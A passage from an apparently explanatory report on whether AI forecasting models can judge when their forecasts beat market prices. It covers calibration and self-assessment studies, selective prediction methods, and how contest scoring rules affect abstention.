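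The overall results show little sign yet that the models' advantage is fading as AI trading grows. Gu and colleagues compared 94,453 forecasts from 18 model set-ups with prices on Kalshi and Polymarket. Five set-ups, including ones using Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were significantly more accurate than the market. These models could see market data, so the result isn't directly comparable with Claude Opus 4.5's overall deficit in Lee and colleagues' test. Tiwari and colleagues also tested their blend on 1,173 questions from late February 2026 onwards. The gain was 0.0023, close to the original 0.0025, but its confidence interval included zero. To measure fading directly, researchers would have to follow the same kinds of market as AI trading grows, and separate the effect of that trading from improvements in the models.

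Errors may last longest in thin markets, because traders earn little by correcting them. If a trader can buy only 100 contracts before the price moves, an advantage of 5 cents per contract is worth $5, less than the $8 that Astral Codex Ten reported for a single commercial AI forecast. Someone who needs an accurate probability for a decision may still find the forecast worth buying.

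## What a model's confidence and disagreement reveal

Anyone can check a market's age and trading volume before paying for an AI forecast, but asking the model whether its forecast will beat the market price would be simpler. To answer well, the model has to judge both how likely the event is and how far to trust that judgment when it differs from the reference forecast.

Let *p* be the true chance of the event, *g* the reference forecast and *f* the model's forecast. The expected gain from using the model instead of the reference is:

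Expected gain = (*g* − *p*)² − (*f* − *p*)²

The market's forecast for the rate cut is 70% and the model's is 55%, so the gain is 0.0225 if the true chance is 55% and −0.0225 if it is 70%.

Nobody knows *p*, so the model has to use an estimate. If it uses its own forecast, it will expect to gain from every disagreement, as noted earlier, and will never abstain. Abstaining requires a second estimate, one that takes the reference into account. Suppose that on learning the market price, the model would move to a point that is a fraction *w* of the way from the reference to its original forecast. The formula then becomes:

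Expected gain = (2*w* − 1) × (*f* − *g*)²

| *w* | Revised estimate for the rate cut | Expected gain from the original 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | +0.0225 |
| 0.75 | 58.75% | +0.0113 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 66.25% | −0.0113 |
| 0 | 70% | −0.0225 |

The gap between the forecasts, which anyone can see, determines how much the choice between them matters. The model is worth using alone only if *w* is above one half, as with the best weight in a blend. A model can tell when it is better than the market only if it can estimate *w*.

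### Why high confidence is not an advantage

Suppose a model gives an event a 95% chance and the market price is 97%. The model is very confident, but even if its forecast is exactly right, its expected gain over the market is only 0.0004. It will be closer to the outcome than the market only if the event doesn't happen, which the model gives a 5% chance.

Now suppose the model gives 50% to an event that the market prices at 80%. The model isn't confident in either outcome, but if 50% is the correct probability, the expected gain is 0.09, or 225 times as much.

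Asking the model for a separate rating of how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. A model has good reason to be sure mostly when there is clear public evidence, and traders can read that evidence too. Its confidence then shows that the question is easy, so the model and the market both forecast it well.

Agreement between several models can mislead in the same way. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, examined 928 forecasts of three-month returns on shares, currencies and other assets. The forecasts came from his company's platform, where seven AI "advisers" each make a forecast. All seven are versions of Google's Gemini with different instructions. He sorted the forecasts by how much the advisers disagreed, and compared the advisers' average forecast with a forecast of no change in price.

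| Disagreement between advisers | Average error of the advisers' mean forecast (percentage points) | Average error of forecasting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Second quarter | 13.14 | 13.09 |
| Third quarter | 16.10 | 15.81 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 |

The advisers mostly agreed about assets whose prices hardly moved, which is why the first column shows smaller errors when they agreed. The second column shows that a forecast of no change did just as well on those assets. However, the correlation between the advisers' average forecast and the actual return was only 0.027, so they had almost no skill that their agreement could have indicated. The result might be different for better forecasters.

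Models also tend to be wrong on the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six Claude and Qwen models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025, the correlation between two models' squared errors averaged 0.62. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising outcome gives every forecaster a large error, but the average was only 0.42 on questions that resolved by the end of 2024.

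### What a large disagreement suggests

A model can improve on the reference only where the two forecasts differ. But there is a good argument that a large difference should make us doubt the model. It has four premises:

1. If two forecasts of the same event are 30 points apart, their distances from the true chance must add up to at least 30 points.
2. The reference is rarely wrong by that much.
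3. The model is wrong by that much more often.
4. The two forecasters' large errors are mostly independent of each other.

So when the model and the market differ by 30 points, the model is probably wrong. The first premise is arithmetic, but whether the others hold depends on the model and the market.

For example, suppose each forecaster is either exactly right or off by 30 percentage points. Suppose also that the model is wrong on 10% of questions, a busy market on 2% and a thin market on 20%.

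| Out of 1,000 questions | Busy market | Thin market |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model is wrong | 98 | 80 |
| Only the market is wrong | 18 | 180 |
| Chance that the model is right, given a 30-point gap | 16% | 69% |
| Expected gain from using the model where there is such a gap | −0.062 | +0.035 |

The model has a 90% chance of being right before we see the market price. That chance falls to 16% if we then find that its forecast is 30 points away from the price in a busy market. The disagreement is still somewhat useful, because the best estimate moves 16% of the way from the market price to the model's forecast, or nearly 5 points.

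The main objection to the argument comes from the thin-market column, where the same model with the same gap is more likely to be right than the market because the second and third premises no longer hold. Which is more likely to be right depends on which makes large errors more often on that kind of question. The model may also be more likely to be right when the market price is near 50%, as Lee and colleagues found with Claude's strong disagreements.

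Whether a wider gap should make us trust the model less depends on the kind of errors it makes. If both forecasters' errors follow bell curves, *w* is the same for every gap and equals the variance of the market's errors divided by the sum of the two variances. A wider gap then makes the choice between the forecasts matter more, but it is no reason to trust the model less. If the model occasionally makes gross mistakes, however, they will be more common among wide gaps, and *w* will fall as the gap grows. Language models do make such mistakes. One in Karkar and Chopra's test confused an academic programme with a trucking show.

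Gu and colleagues looked for this pattern in twelve models. For each forecast, they noted which side of the bet the model favoured at the market price and whether that side won. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, favoured the winning side more than half the time when their forecasts were close to the price, but less than 30% of the time when their forecasts were 50 points away. The rate fell more gradually for three others and stayed about level for Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6.

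Part of the decline is mechanical. A model 50 points away from the price must favour a side that costs 50 cents or less. If those prices were correct and spread evenly between 0 and 50 cents, that side would win only 25% of the time. A win rate a little below 30% therefore suggests that the widest disagreements contained little information, not that the models were worse than useless.

The level win rates of Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 are more impressive, because correct prices would have made those rates fall. But these two models rarely moved far from the market. About 94% of Gemini 3's forecasts and 89% of Claude's were within 15 points of the price. Only 1% of Gemini 3's and 3% of Claude's, roughly 100 forecasts for each model, were between 25 and 50 points away. Their overall accuracy was almost the same as the market's. The models may have had good judgment about when to disagree,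 but the sample of large disagreements is too small to be sure.

### Should forecasters who know each other's views agree?

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved a surprising result about disagreement in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Two people must give an event the same probability if three conditions hold:

- They had the same probabilities before seeing any evidence.
- Both update those probabilities correctly, by Bayes' rule.
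- Their current probabilities are common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on.

They do not need to share their evidence. If one person learns that the other's probability is 70%, that number is evidence about what the other has seen. If the other stays at 70% after hearing a reply of 55%, that is further evidence. Under Aumann's conditions, their probabilities must be equal once both people have taken all of this into account.

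The theorem does not imply that the two should settle on the midpoint between their forecasts. Suppose the market and the model both start at 50% on the rate cut. The traders' evidence takes the market to 70%, and separate evidence takes the model to 55%. Together, the two sets of evidence justify 74%, higher than either forecast, because the model's evidence also favours a cut, though only weakly. If the traders already have the model's evidence, the right answer is 70%. If the model has all the traders' evidence and further evidence against a cut, the right answer is 55%. The right response to a disagreement therefore depends on what each side has seen, which the two probabilities alone do not show.

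A language model and a market meet none of the three conditions. Traders start from different beliefs, and the price also reflects how much money each is willing to risk. They don't normally see the model's forecast, so it isn't common knowledge. The model may give different probabilities when someone repeats or rewords the question, which a perfect Bayesian wouldn't do.

Aumann's theorem suggests that a model needs a reason to keep its own forecast after seeing the market price, though it does not require the model to adopt that price. One good reason is evidence that traders probably lack, such as an article published since the last trade. Another is a weakness in the market, such as thin trading.

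**Do models respond sensibly to the reference?** Tiwari and colleagues collected forecasts from the same four models with and without the reference forecast in their instructions. If a model used the reference perfectly, blending its forecast with the reference could not improve it, so the best blend would give the model's forecast a weight of 1.

| | Reference hidden | Reference shown |
|---|---|---|
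| Average distance from the reference | 12.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Brier score of the models' own forecasts | 0.1017 | 0.0979 |
| Weight on the models when blended with the reference | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Combination value | 0.0015 | 0.0007 |

The models moved towards the reference and became slightly more accurate, but the combination value halved. If they had moved every forecast the same fraction of the way towards the reference, the combination value would have stayed the same and the weight on their remaining disagreement would have risen. If they had identified their own errors, they would have dropped the bad disagreements and kept the good ones, and both numbers would probably have risen. Instead, they lost more of the useful disagreement than of the useless disagreement. Tiwari and colleagues say this is consistent with the models imitating the reference, but does not prove it.

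Better instructions may improve a model's forecasts. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on whether particular words would come up in companies' earnings calls. Asking a model to treat the market probability as a baseline and evaluate it produced better-calibrated forecasts, especially when the market was uncertain. This result covers one narrow type of market and does not show that the model can tell when to depart from the price.

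### Asking models whether they will beat the reference

Tiwari and colleagues also tested directly whether models could tell when their own forecasts would beat the reference. The models first made their forecasts without seeing the reference. A second prompt then gave each model both numbers and asked it, before the outcome was known, for the probability that its own forecast would have the lower squared error. The researchers compared both these answers and several other signals, including the models' stated confidence, with what happened.

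They measured each signal by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen forecast that beat the reference than for a randomly chosen one that did not, counting ties as half. A useless signal has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The AUC depends only on how the signal ranks the forecasts, so a model that is overconfident by the same amount on every question does not lower it.

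| Signal | AUC on its own | AUC after fitting to past results |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, gpt-oss-20b | 0.488 | 0.548 |
| Stated confidence, gpt-oss-120b | 0.463 | 0.572 |
| Stated confidence, Llama 8B | 0.501 | 0.533 |
| Stated confidence, Llama 70B | 0.474 | 0.560 |
| How close the forecast is to 0% or 100% | 0.552 | 0.562 |
| Disagreement | 0.589 | 0.608 |
| Comparative self-assessment | 0.594 | 0.611 |
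| Estimate from past results, using the source and the available signals | – | 0.681 |

Stated confidence was no better than chance at predicting when a model would beat the market, and in both model families it was less useful for the larger model. With almost 5,000 questions, luck typically moves an AUC by about 0.01, so the score of 0.463 probably reflects a real tendency to lose to the market when stated confidence is high. This may be because the market price can be even more extreme than the model's forecast. If the model puts an outcome at 95% and the market puts it at 97%, the model wins only if the outcome doesn't happen, in which case both are badly wrong.

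Self-assessment did better, putting the winner first in about 59 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 for a coin toss. Measuring disagreement worked almost as well, without asking the model anything.

The most successful signal came from a regression fitted to resolved questions. It learned how winning was related to the question's source and the signals available at the time, so it used more than each model's past win rate. It scored 0.681, while self-assessment fitted to past results in the same way, which is the fairest comparison, scored 0.611. A statistician with past results could therefore predict a model's wins better than the model could, though still far from perfectly.

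One limit of these results is that the four models are fairly small, had no access to search and had training cutoffs in 2023 or 2024. Much stronger models may be better at judging themselves.

The second is that predicting whether the model will beat the market is partly predicting the outcome. Suppose a market correctly prices a set of events at 10%, and a model forecasts 5% on half of them and 20% on the rest. The model wins on 90% of the questions where it forecast 5%, because most of the events do not happen, and on only 10% of those where it forecast 20%. A signal that showed only whether the model was below the market would therefore predict wins with an AUC of 0.90. Yet each of the model's forecasts has a worse expected score than the market's, so it would be best to always use the market's forecast.

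All the AUCs in the table could include some of this effect, because even a self-assessment may only repeat the model's forecast. A better test would check whether self-assessment adds information beyond the chance of winning that the forecast already implies. It would also have the model estimate its expected gain in Brier score instead of its chance of winning. Self-assessment was less useful than the signal based on past results for finding the questions where blending helped most.

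### Overconfidence on forecasting questions

A model can be too confident overall, or it can fail to tell its good forecasts from its bad ones. The first problem is easier to fix, because a statistician can lower every stated confidence to match the model's record. That adjustment can't separate good forecasts from bad ones if the model is equally confident in both.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested calibration with KalshiBench, a set of 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025. Five models answered yes or no to each question and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Depending on the model, 15% to 32% of the answers given with more than 90% confidence were wrong. A calibrated forecaster would have been wrong on fewer than 10%.

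However, several models probably misunderstood the question. They were supposed to give their confidence that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave a confidence below 50 only once. It was almost certainly reporting confidence in its own answer. If so, Nel counted a confident "no" as a confident "yes", and the model's very poor calibration score is mostly an artefact. Three other models show milder signs of the same misunderstanding.

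Claude Opus 4.5's probabilities largely match its answers, so its results are more reliable. It gave 20 events a chance of 90% or more, averaging 95%, and 14 of them happened. It gave 36 events a chance below 10%, averaging 5%, and seven happened. The model was too confident at both ends of the scale, though the samples are small.

That does not show how Claude compared with traders, because Nel measured skill against the overall frequency of "yes" outcomes, not against Kalshi's prices. Calibration alone doesn't settle the comparison either, since a model can be overconfident and still beat a thinly traded market, or be perfectly calibrated and add nothing to the prices in a busy one.

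**Bets as a signal of confidence.** A model might reveal more about its confidence if it had something at stake. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) had three models predict whether six other models would correctly answer 100 maths and logic questions. In one version of the test, they bet imaginary currency on each prediction.

| Size of bet | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 coins | 871 | 73.9% |
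| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Bet size clearly distinguished safer predictions from riskier ones. But four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, so a large bet may often have meant only that a strong model faced an easy question. A reference forecast based on each model's usual success rate would have made the same distinction.

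Such a reference would also have been hard to beat. Always predicting success for the four strong models and failure for the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the betting models. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the betting models had to learn from feedback which models were strong, and they reached 87% in the last of the four rounds. Still, their bets do not show that they could tell which of their predictions were better than the reference's.

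### Do models know what they can do?

Coding tasks also help test whether models know their own abilities, because a program can check whether each attempt succeeded. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they could not. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models improved from one generation to the next.

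A second experiment resembles the decision to abstain. The researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row, and the model could accept or decline each one. An accepted contract paid $1 if the model solved the task and cost it $1 if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered.

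After seeing its own failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many as before and made roughly no profit. Claude had become more cautious, which let it make better use of its limited ability to tell which tasks it would succeed at, though that ability had not improved. The models' decisions were broadly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high.

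A record of past results might help a forecasting model in the same way, by teaching it to use the reference more often. But the model would learn much more slowly, because a single loss to the market may be bad luck, while a failed program is clear evidence that the task was too hard.

Working longer on a task did not reliably make models better at predicting their own success either. In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to update their estimated chance of success during longer software tasks. Only four predicted success significantly better after finishing than at the start, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Forecasting agents that search the news over many steps could have a similar problem, but this experiment did not test them.

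Overconfidence also persists in newer models. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to predict their success on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer terminal. GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B did so by 38 to 41. All the models lowered their estimates on the harder of two sets of tasks, but not by enough.

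A model can more easily predict whether its program will work than whether its forecast will improve on a market price. Both outcomes depend on the task and the model's abilities, but the second also depends on how much the traders have missed.

### The missing test

As of early December 2026, no published test appears to have asked leading models to estimate whether their forecasts will beat a live market price. Existing studies cover parts of the question. Tiwari and colleagues asked models to compare themselves with a reference, but used small models and questions that had already resolved. Gu and colleagues compared much stronger models with market prices, but inferred the models' judgment from their forecasts instead of asking for it. Li and colleagues tested recent Claude models on Polymarket questions in 2026, but compared them only with the overall frequency of "yes" outcomes.

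A direct test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers would record a model's forecast before it saw the price, then show it the price and ask for a revised probability and the expected gain from keeping its original forecast. Once the outcomes were known, they could check whether the model had gained more where it predicted it would. They could also check whether its predicted gains were more useful than trading volume, the market's age and the size of the disagreement, which are available without asking the model for an estimate. The main drawback is the time required. With the spread assumed earlier, confirming a gain of 0.01 would take about 1,760 independent questions on which the model predicted it would do better.

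## Selective prediction: forecasting only where an advantage is expected

A rule for choosing between the model's forecast and a reference forecast needs a signal and a threshold. The signal, which might be trading volume or the model's self-assessment, ranks questions by how much the model is likely to help. The threshold determines how far down that ranking to use the model's forecast before switching to the reference. Machine-learning researchers have studied such rules for decades under the name "selective prediction", though usually for systems with no reference forecast to fall back on.

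### Chow's rule and the risk-coverage curve

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces selective prediction to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 was working on machines that read printed characters. If such a machine cannot distinguish whether a mark is a 3 or an 8, it can reject the mark and leave it to a person.

Under Chow's rule, a machine should reject a mark when guessing would cost more on average than rejecting. Suppose a mistake costs $1 and a rejection costs 20 cents of someone's time. If the best guess has a 90% chance of being right, guessing costs 10 cents on average, so the machine should guess. If the chance is only 70%, guessing costs 30 cents on average, so it should reject the mark. In general, it should reject whenever the chance of a mistake is higher than the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of a mistake.

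The rule requires someone to put a price on both outcomes, which can be difficult. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver. They use an alternative that Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener set out in 2010, which needs no prices, only two measurements:

- **Coverage** is the share of cases that the system answers.
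- **Selective risk** is the system's average loss on the cases it answers.

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every level of coverage. Suppose a model makes four forecasts with squared errors of 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, ordered from most to least confident. Its selective risk is 0.01 if it answers only the first question, 0.025 if it answers the first two, 0.047 if it answers the first three and 0.125 if it answers all four.

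The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises the ranking in one number. Here it is the average of the four risks, about 0.052. A random order would give 0.125 on average, so this model's confidence predicts its errors well.

The curve does not determine what share of cases the system should answer. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to decide. The system can answer as many cases as possible without exceeding a maximum risk, or make the risk as low as possible while meeting a minimum coverage.

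Selective prediction works very well on some tasks. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested an image classifier that was wrong on about 6.5% of a standard set of small photographs. When it answered only the 79% of photographs on which it was most confident, its error rate fell to 0.9%. The method uses only the order of the confidence scores, so they did not have to be accurate probabilities. In 2019 they trained a network to classify images and decide which to reject at the same time, so that it could specialise in the images it would answer. This lowered the error rate further when the same share of images was answered.

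### When abstaining means using the reference

When an AI forecaster abstains, the reference forecast from the market, crowd or experts is still available, whereas an image classifier that rejects a photograph leaves no answer. Abstaining therefore incurs the reference's squared error on that question, and the relevant loss from forecasting is the model's squared error minus the reference's.

The penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule then differs from question to question. The model should answer if its expected error is lower than the reference's. Both expected errors include the uncertainty of the event itself, *p*(1 − *p*), which cancels out in the comparison.

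In ordinary selective prediction, that uncertainty is a major reason to abstain, so the gate would keep a forecast of 95% and reject one of 50%. In the earlier example, the market is at 97% on the first question and 80% on the second. If a gate based on relative error could keep only one of these forecasts, it would keep the 50% forecast.

The purpose of coverage also changes. An image classifier is more useful if it answers more cases, but a forecaster who already has the reference gets nothing from a higher coverage as such. The aim is to maximise the total gain:

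Gain per question asked = coverage × average gain on the questions answered

Lee and colleagues' Kalshi results show the difference. They grouped Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts by how far the market price was from 50%. The table adds the groups one at a time, starting with the prices closest to 50%. The gains are rough estimates from the published skill scores and assume that prices were calibrated and evenly spread within each group.

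| Questions on which Claude replaces the market | Coverage | Average gain where used | Gain per question asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price within 10 points of 50% | 17% | 0.074 | 0.013 |
| Within 20 points | 31% | 0.049 | 0.015 |
| Within 40 points | 66% | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| All | 100% | −0.006 | −0.006 |

The average gain is highest at 17% coverage, but the total gain is highest at 31%, because Claude was still slightly better than the market in the second group. A gate should keep adding questions as long as the *next* ones have a positive expected gain.

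Setting a maximum risk and answering as many questions as possible would work badly here. If Claude only had to do no worse than the market on average, the gate would use it on at least 66% of the questions and lose more than two-thirds of the available gain. These groups also come from the same 150 markets in which the pattern was found, so a gate built on them would probably gain less on new markets.

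Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not build, a gate that would choose between using the market price, forecasting immediately, and searching the web before forecasting. Another possible signal in their data is the number of searches Claude chose to make. Claude beat the market when it made four to seven searches (a skill score of +0.109) and did worse than the market when it made more than twelve (−0.115) or fewer than four (−0.811). However, the number of searches may reflect the kind of question, in which case limiting every forecast to seven searches would not help.

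### How accurate a gate has to be

Suppose a model improves on the reference by 0.05 Brier points on 20 questions out of 100 and is worse by 0.03 on the other 80. Using the model on every question makes the average score 0.014 worse than the reference. A perfect gate, which uses the model only on the 20 questions where it is better and the reference on the rest, makes the average over all 100 questions 0.010 better. Real gates miss some of those 20 questions and let through some of the other 80.

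| Gate | Good questions let through | Bad questions let through | Coverage | Gain per question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the model | 100% | 100% | 100% | −0.0140 |
| Loose | 80% | 40% | 48% | −0.0016 |
| Medium | 60% | 20% | 28% | +0.0012 |
| Medium, slightly less accurate | 60% | 25% | 32% | 0 |
| Strict | 40% | 9% | 15% | +0.0018 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 20% | +0.0100 |

The medium gate lets through 12 good questions, which gain 0.60 in total, and 16 bad ones, which lose 0.48. The net gain is 0.12, or 0.0012 per question across all 100 questions. If the gate let through 20 bad questions instead of 16, the losses would cancel the gains.

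The bad questions matter so much because there are more of them. Together they could lose 2.4 points, while the good questions could gain only 1. A gate is therefore worth having only if it lets through good questions at more than 2.4 times the rate of bad ones, which means that more than 37.5% of the questions it lets through must be good, although only 20% of all questions are.

The strict gate misses most of the good questions but yields a larger gain than the medium gate. The loose, medium and strict gates could all use the same signal with different thresholds. If the signal follows bell curves of equal width for good and bad questions, all three gates correspond to an AUC of about 0.78.

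In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, the best signal for predicting when a model would beat the reference was based on past results and had an AUC of 0.68. With a signal that accurate and the best possible threshold, the gain in this example would be about 0.0004, or 4% of what a perfect gate could achieve. With an AUC of 0.59, the figure for the models' self-assessments, the gain would be practically zero. These estimates are rough because the AUCs measured how well the signals predicted wins, not the size of the gains. A less accurate gate would also be enough if a model had larger advantages or had an advantage on more questions.

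The medium gate's average gain on the questions it lets through is only about 0.0043, which would be very hard to confirm. With the spread of 0.15 assumed earlier, a test would need about 9,600 such questions, and getting that many would take about 34,000 questions before gating.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that looks good on past questions may have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv developed a method that limits this risk by using a set of cases that played no part in training the model:

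1. Sort the cases by the model's confidence.
2. Try a threshold and count the mistakes among the cases above it.
3. Find the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count. This is the rate at which so few mistakes would have only a small chance of occurring, such as 5%.
4. If that rate is below the target, try a lower threshold to increase coverage. Otherwise, try a higher one.

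The third step uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of any number of mistakes in a fixed number of independent cases. If there are 100 cases above the threshold and no mistakes, the highest plausible error rate is 3.0%. To allow for trying several thresholds, the method divides the 5% by the number of tries. It halves the range each time, so 5,000 cases need only 13 tries. Dividing by 13 raises the highest plausible error rate in this example to 5.4%.

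On the photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv set a target error rate of 1% and allowed a 0.1% chance that the guarantee would fail. These settings produced the gate with 79% coverage, which had an error rate of 0.9% on new photographs.

The binomial calculation requires every answer to be either right or wrong. A forecaster could count wins against the reference in the same way, but a high win rate does not guarantee a positive average gain. Other formulas put limits on the average gain itself, but they can require many questions. The gain on a single question can be anywhere from −1 to +1. If we assume nothing else, an observed average gain of 0.01 would need about 60,000 questions above the threshold before we could be 95% sure that the true gain was positive. A formula that also uses the observed spread of 0.15 reduces this to about 4,500. Both figures are for a single threshold chosen in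 advance.

**Conformal risk control** is a newer method that limits the average loss on the next case, instead of ensuring with high probability that the true error rate is below a target. It adds a small safety margin to the loss observed on past cases, then chooses the least strict threshold that stays within the limit. The standard version works only if a stricter threshold can never increase the loss. Relative error fails this condition because a stricter threshold may exclude questions on which the model would have beaten the market, crowd or experts.

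One way to avoid this is to count only the harm, which is how much worse the model does than the reference when it loses. With 1,000 past questions and a limit of 0.005 per question, the observed harm would have to be at most about 0.004.

But such a limit would exclude many good forecasts. Suppose the true chance of the rate cut is 55%, the model's forecast is also 55%, and the market's is 70%. When the cut happens, which is 55% of the time, the model's Brier score is 0.1125 worse than the market's. The average harm, counting the other 45% of cases as zero, is 0.062, so the gate could use the model on only about one question in 15, even if every question were as favorable as this one.

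**Changing events weaken all these guarantees**, which assume that future questions resemble past ones. Forecasting questions change more from year to year than photographs of cats and trucks do. An election year brings more questions about politics, traders may start using AI, and a company may replace the model with a new version with no track record. Questions that resolve quickly also enter the record first, so it provides little evidence about slower ones.

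A small change in the mix of questions can turn the medium gate's gain into a loss. Suppose the gate still lets through 60% of good questions and 20% of bad ones, but the share of good questions falls from 20% to 15%. Its gain of 0.0012 becomes a loss of 0.0006. The gate breaks even when one question in six is good, and its operator could not detect the loss until enough outcomes had come in. Basing the threshold on recent questions alone makes it adapt faster, but leaves fewer questions to estimate it from. Correlated questions weaken the guarantees further, because the formulas treat every past question as independent.

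### Testing the signals on forecasts

Tiwari and colleagues used a relative risk-coverage curve to compare several signals on their 4,974 questions. For each signal, they ranked the questions, calculated the average gain at every level of coverage, and then averaged those gains across all levels. The table reverses the sign of the published figures, so higher is better.

| Ranking | Area under the relative curve, as a gain | Share of the distance from random to oracle |
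|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0025 | 0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.0029 | 11% |
| Comparative self-assessment | 0.0037 | 31% |
| Past results | 0.0050 | 65% |
| Oracle | 0.0064 | 100% |

Ranking by the models' stated confidence was barely better than a random order, even though Tiwari and colleagues used past results to decide whether high confidence was a good or a bad sign. Ranking by self-assessment was better, and ranking by past results was better still, with an advantage of 0.0021 over stated confidence (95% confidence interval 0.0014 to 0.0028).

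The paper does not define the oracle, which probably did not use the actual gain on each question. Those gains had a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a ranking by actual gain should score several times higher than 0.0064. The 65% therefore does not mean that past results captured two-thirds of the possible gain.

The gains in this test come from blending the models with the reference, so the test does not show when a model should replace the reference. The blend already gives the models little weight where their past record is poor, and it improved on the reference by 0.0025 on average, which is why even a random order has a positive score.

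A better ranking also does not prove that abstaining would have helped. If the best half of the questions had an average gain of 0.005, using the blend on that half alone would gain 0.0025 per question asked, no more than using it everywhere. Abstaining on the rest helps only if the blend makes those forecasts worse on average. The gain at each level of coverage would show whether it does, which a single area under the curve cannot.

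### Why contests discourage abstention

Forecasting contests could provide much of the evidence about gates, but their rules encourage entrants to answer every question. According to Dominus, a model must forecast at least 95% of the questions on ForecastBench to appear on the leaderboard, and the organisers fill in each missing forecast with a probability of 50%.

A forecast of 50% always gets a Brier score of 0.25, while the market price on the due date scored 0.077 on average. Skipping 5% of the market questions instead of using that price would therefore raise an entrant's average score on market questions by almost 0.009, cancelling most of the gain from a perfect gate in the example above.

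The original rules were more favourable to entrants that abstained. If a team did not forecast a market question, the organisers filled in the crowd's forecast from the due date, partly so that teams could not gain an advantage just by collecting prices from the market sites. Under the current rules, an entrant can still abstain in effect by submitting the market price it was shown. But that price is ten days old, and readers of the leaderboard cannot tell whether the entrant deliberately abstained or just copied the price.

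Metaculus discourages abstention differently, by ranking bots on the sum of their peer scores, which compare each forecast with those of the other entrants. A skipped question scores zero. In spring 2026, Metaculus noted two bots whose average scores would have put them in the top five. One answered 137 of the 297 questions and came 21st, and the other answered 51 and came 41st. To match the winner's total from 51 questions, a bot would have needed an average score of 107, more than five times the winner's average.

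The prizes add to the pressure to answer questions rather than skip them. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, prizes are proportional to the square of the total score, so a bot with half the total of another receives a quarter as much money. A skipped question also scores zero, which represents the average entrant's score and is therefore a poor substitute for a reference forecast. A bot with nothing to add to a market price would usually do better to submit that price than to skip the question.

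An older Metaculus scoring system, which the site began to replace in March 2024, came closer to rewarding abstention. It compared each forecast with the median of the others, so skipping a question scored the same as agreeing with the crowd. But the prize formula multiplied the result by coverage, so someone who skipped half the questions lost half of what they would otherwise have received.

These rules make sense because averages based on few questions are noisy, and a bot that answers 51 questions may have been lucky. Ranking entrants by average score alone might also make it best to answer a few favourable questions and stop. The solution is to count every question in the total and give each abstention the reference's score.

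### Scoring that would reward abstention

A contest could test selective prediction by recording each system's forecast before it sees the reference forecast, then showing it the reference and asking whether to use its own forecast or abstain. A system that abstained would receive the reference's Brier score, based on the price when the system made its forecast. The contest would rank systems by their total gain over the reference on all questions, so a system that always abstained would score zero.

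ForecastBench's organisers would only have to score abstentions as zero to support selective prediction, because the difficulty adjustment that Bastani and colleagues describe already subtracts the market's Brier score on market questions.

Because the contest would have a forecast for every question, it could also measure the quality of the gate separately from that of the forecasts. In the example above, using the model on 28 of the 100 questions, picked at random, would lose 0.0039 per question asked. Using it on the 28 selected by the medium gate gains 0.0012, so the gate's selection improves the result by 0.0051 per question asked.

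This system would not stop the gambling that Paleka and colleagues warn about, because an entrant that abstains gives up the chance of a lucky win. Paying entrants in proportion to their total gain, counting losses as well as profits, would remove the reward for coming first.

A small penalty for each forecast would give systems a reason to abstain. With a penalty of 0.0025, a system that can revise its forecast after seeing the reference should depart from the reference only if its revised estimate differs by more than five percentage points. Suppose a model puts the rate cut at 55%, then revises to 66.25% after seeing the market's 70%. Its expected gain from departing from the market would be only 0.0014, so it should abstain. The penalty could also reflect the cost of running the model.

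Another approach lets forecasters choose their stakes. In a typical wagering mechanism, each participant submits a probability and a stake, and those who score better take money from those who score worse. A forecaster can abstain by staking nothing, or take part to a limited extent by staking a small amount. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) applies such mechanisms to language models.

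## Learning to defer and learning to blend

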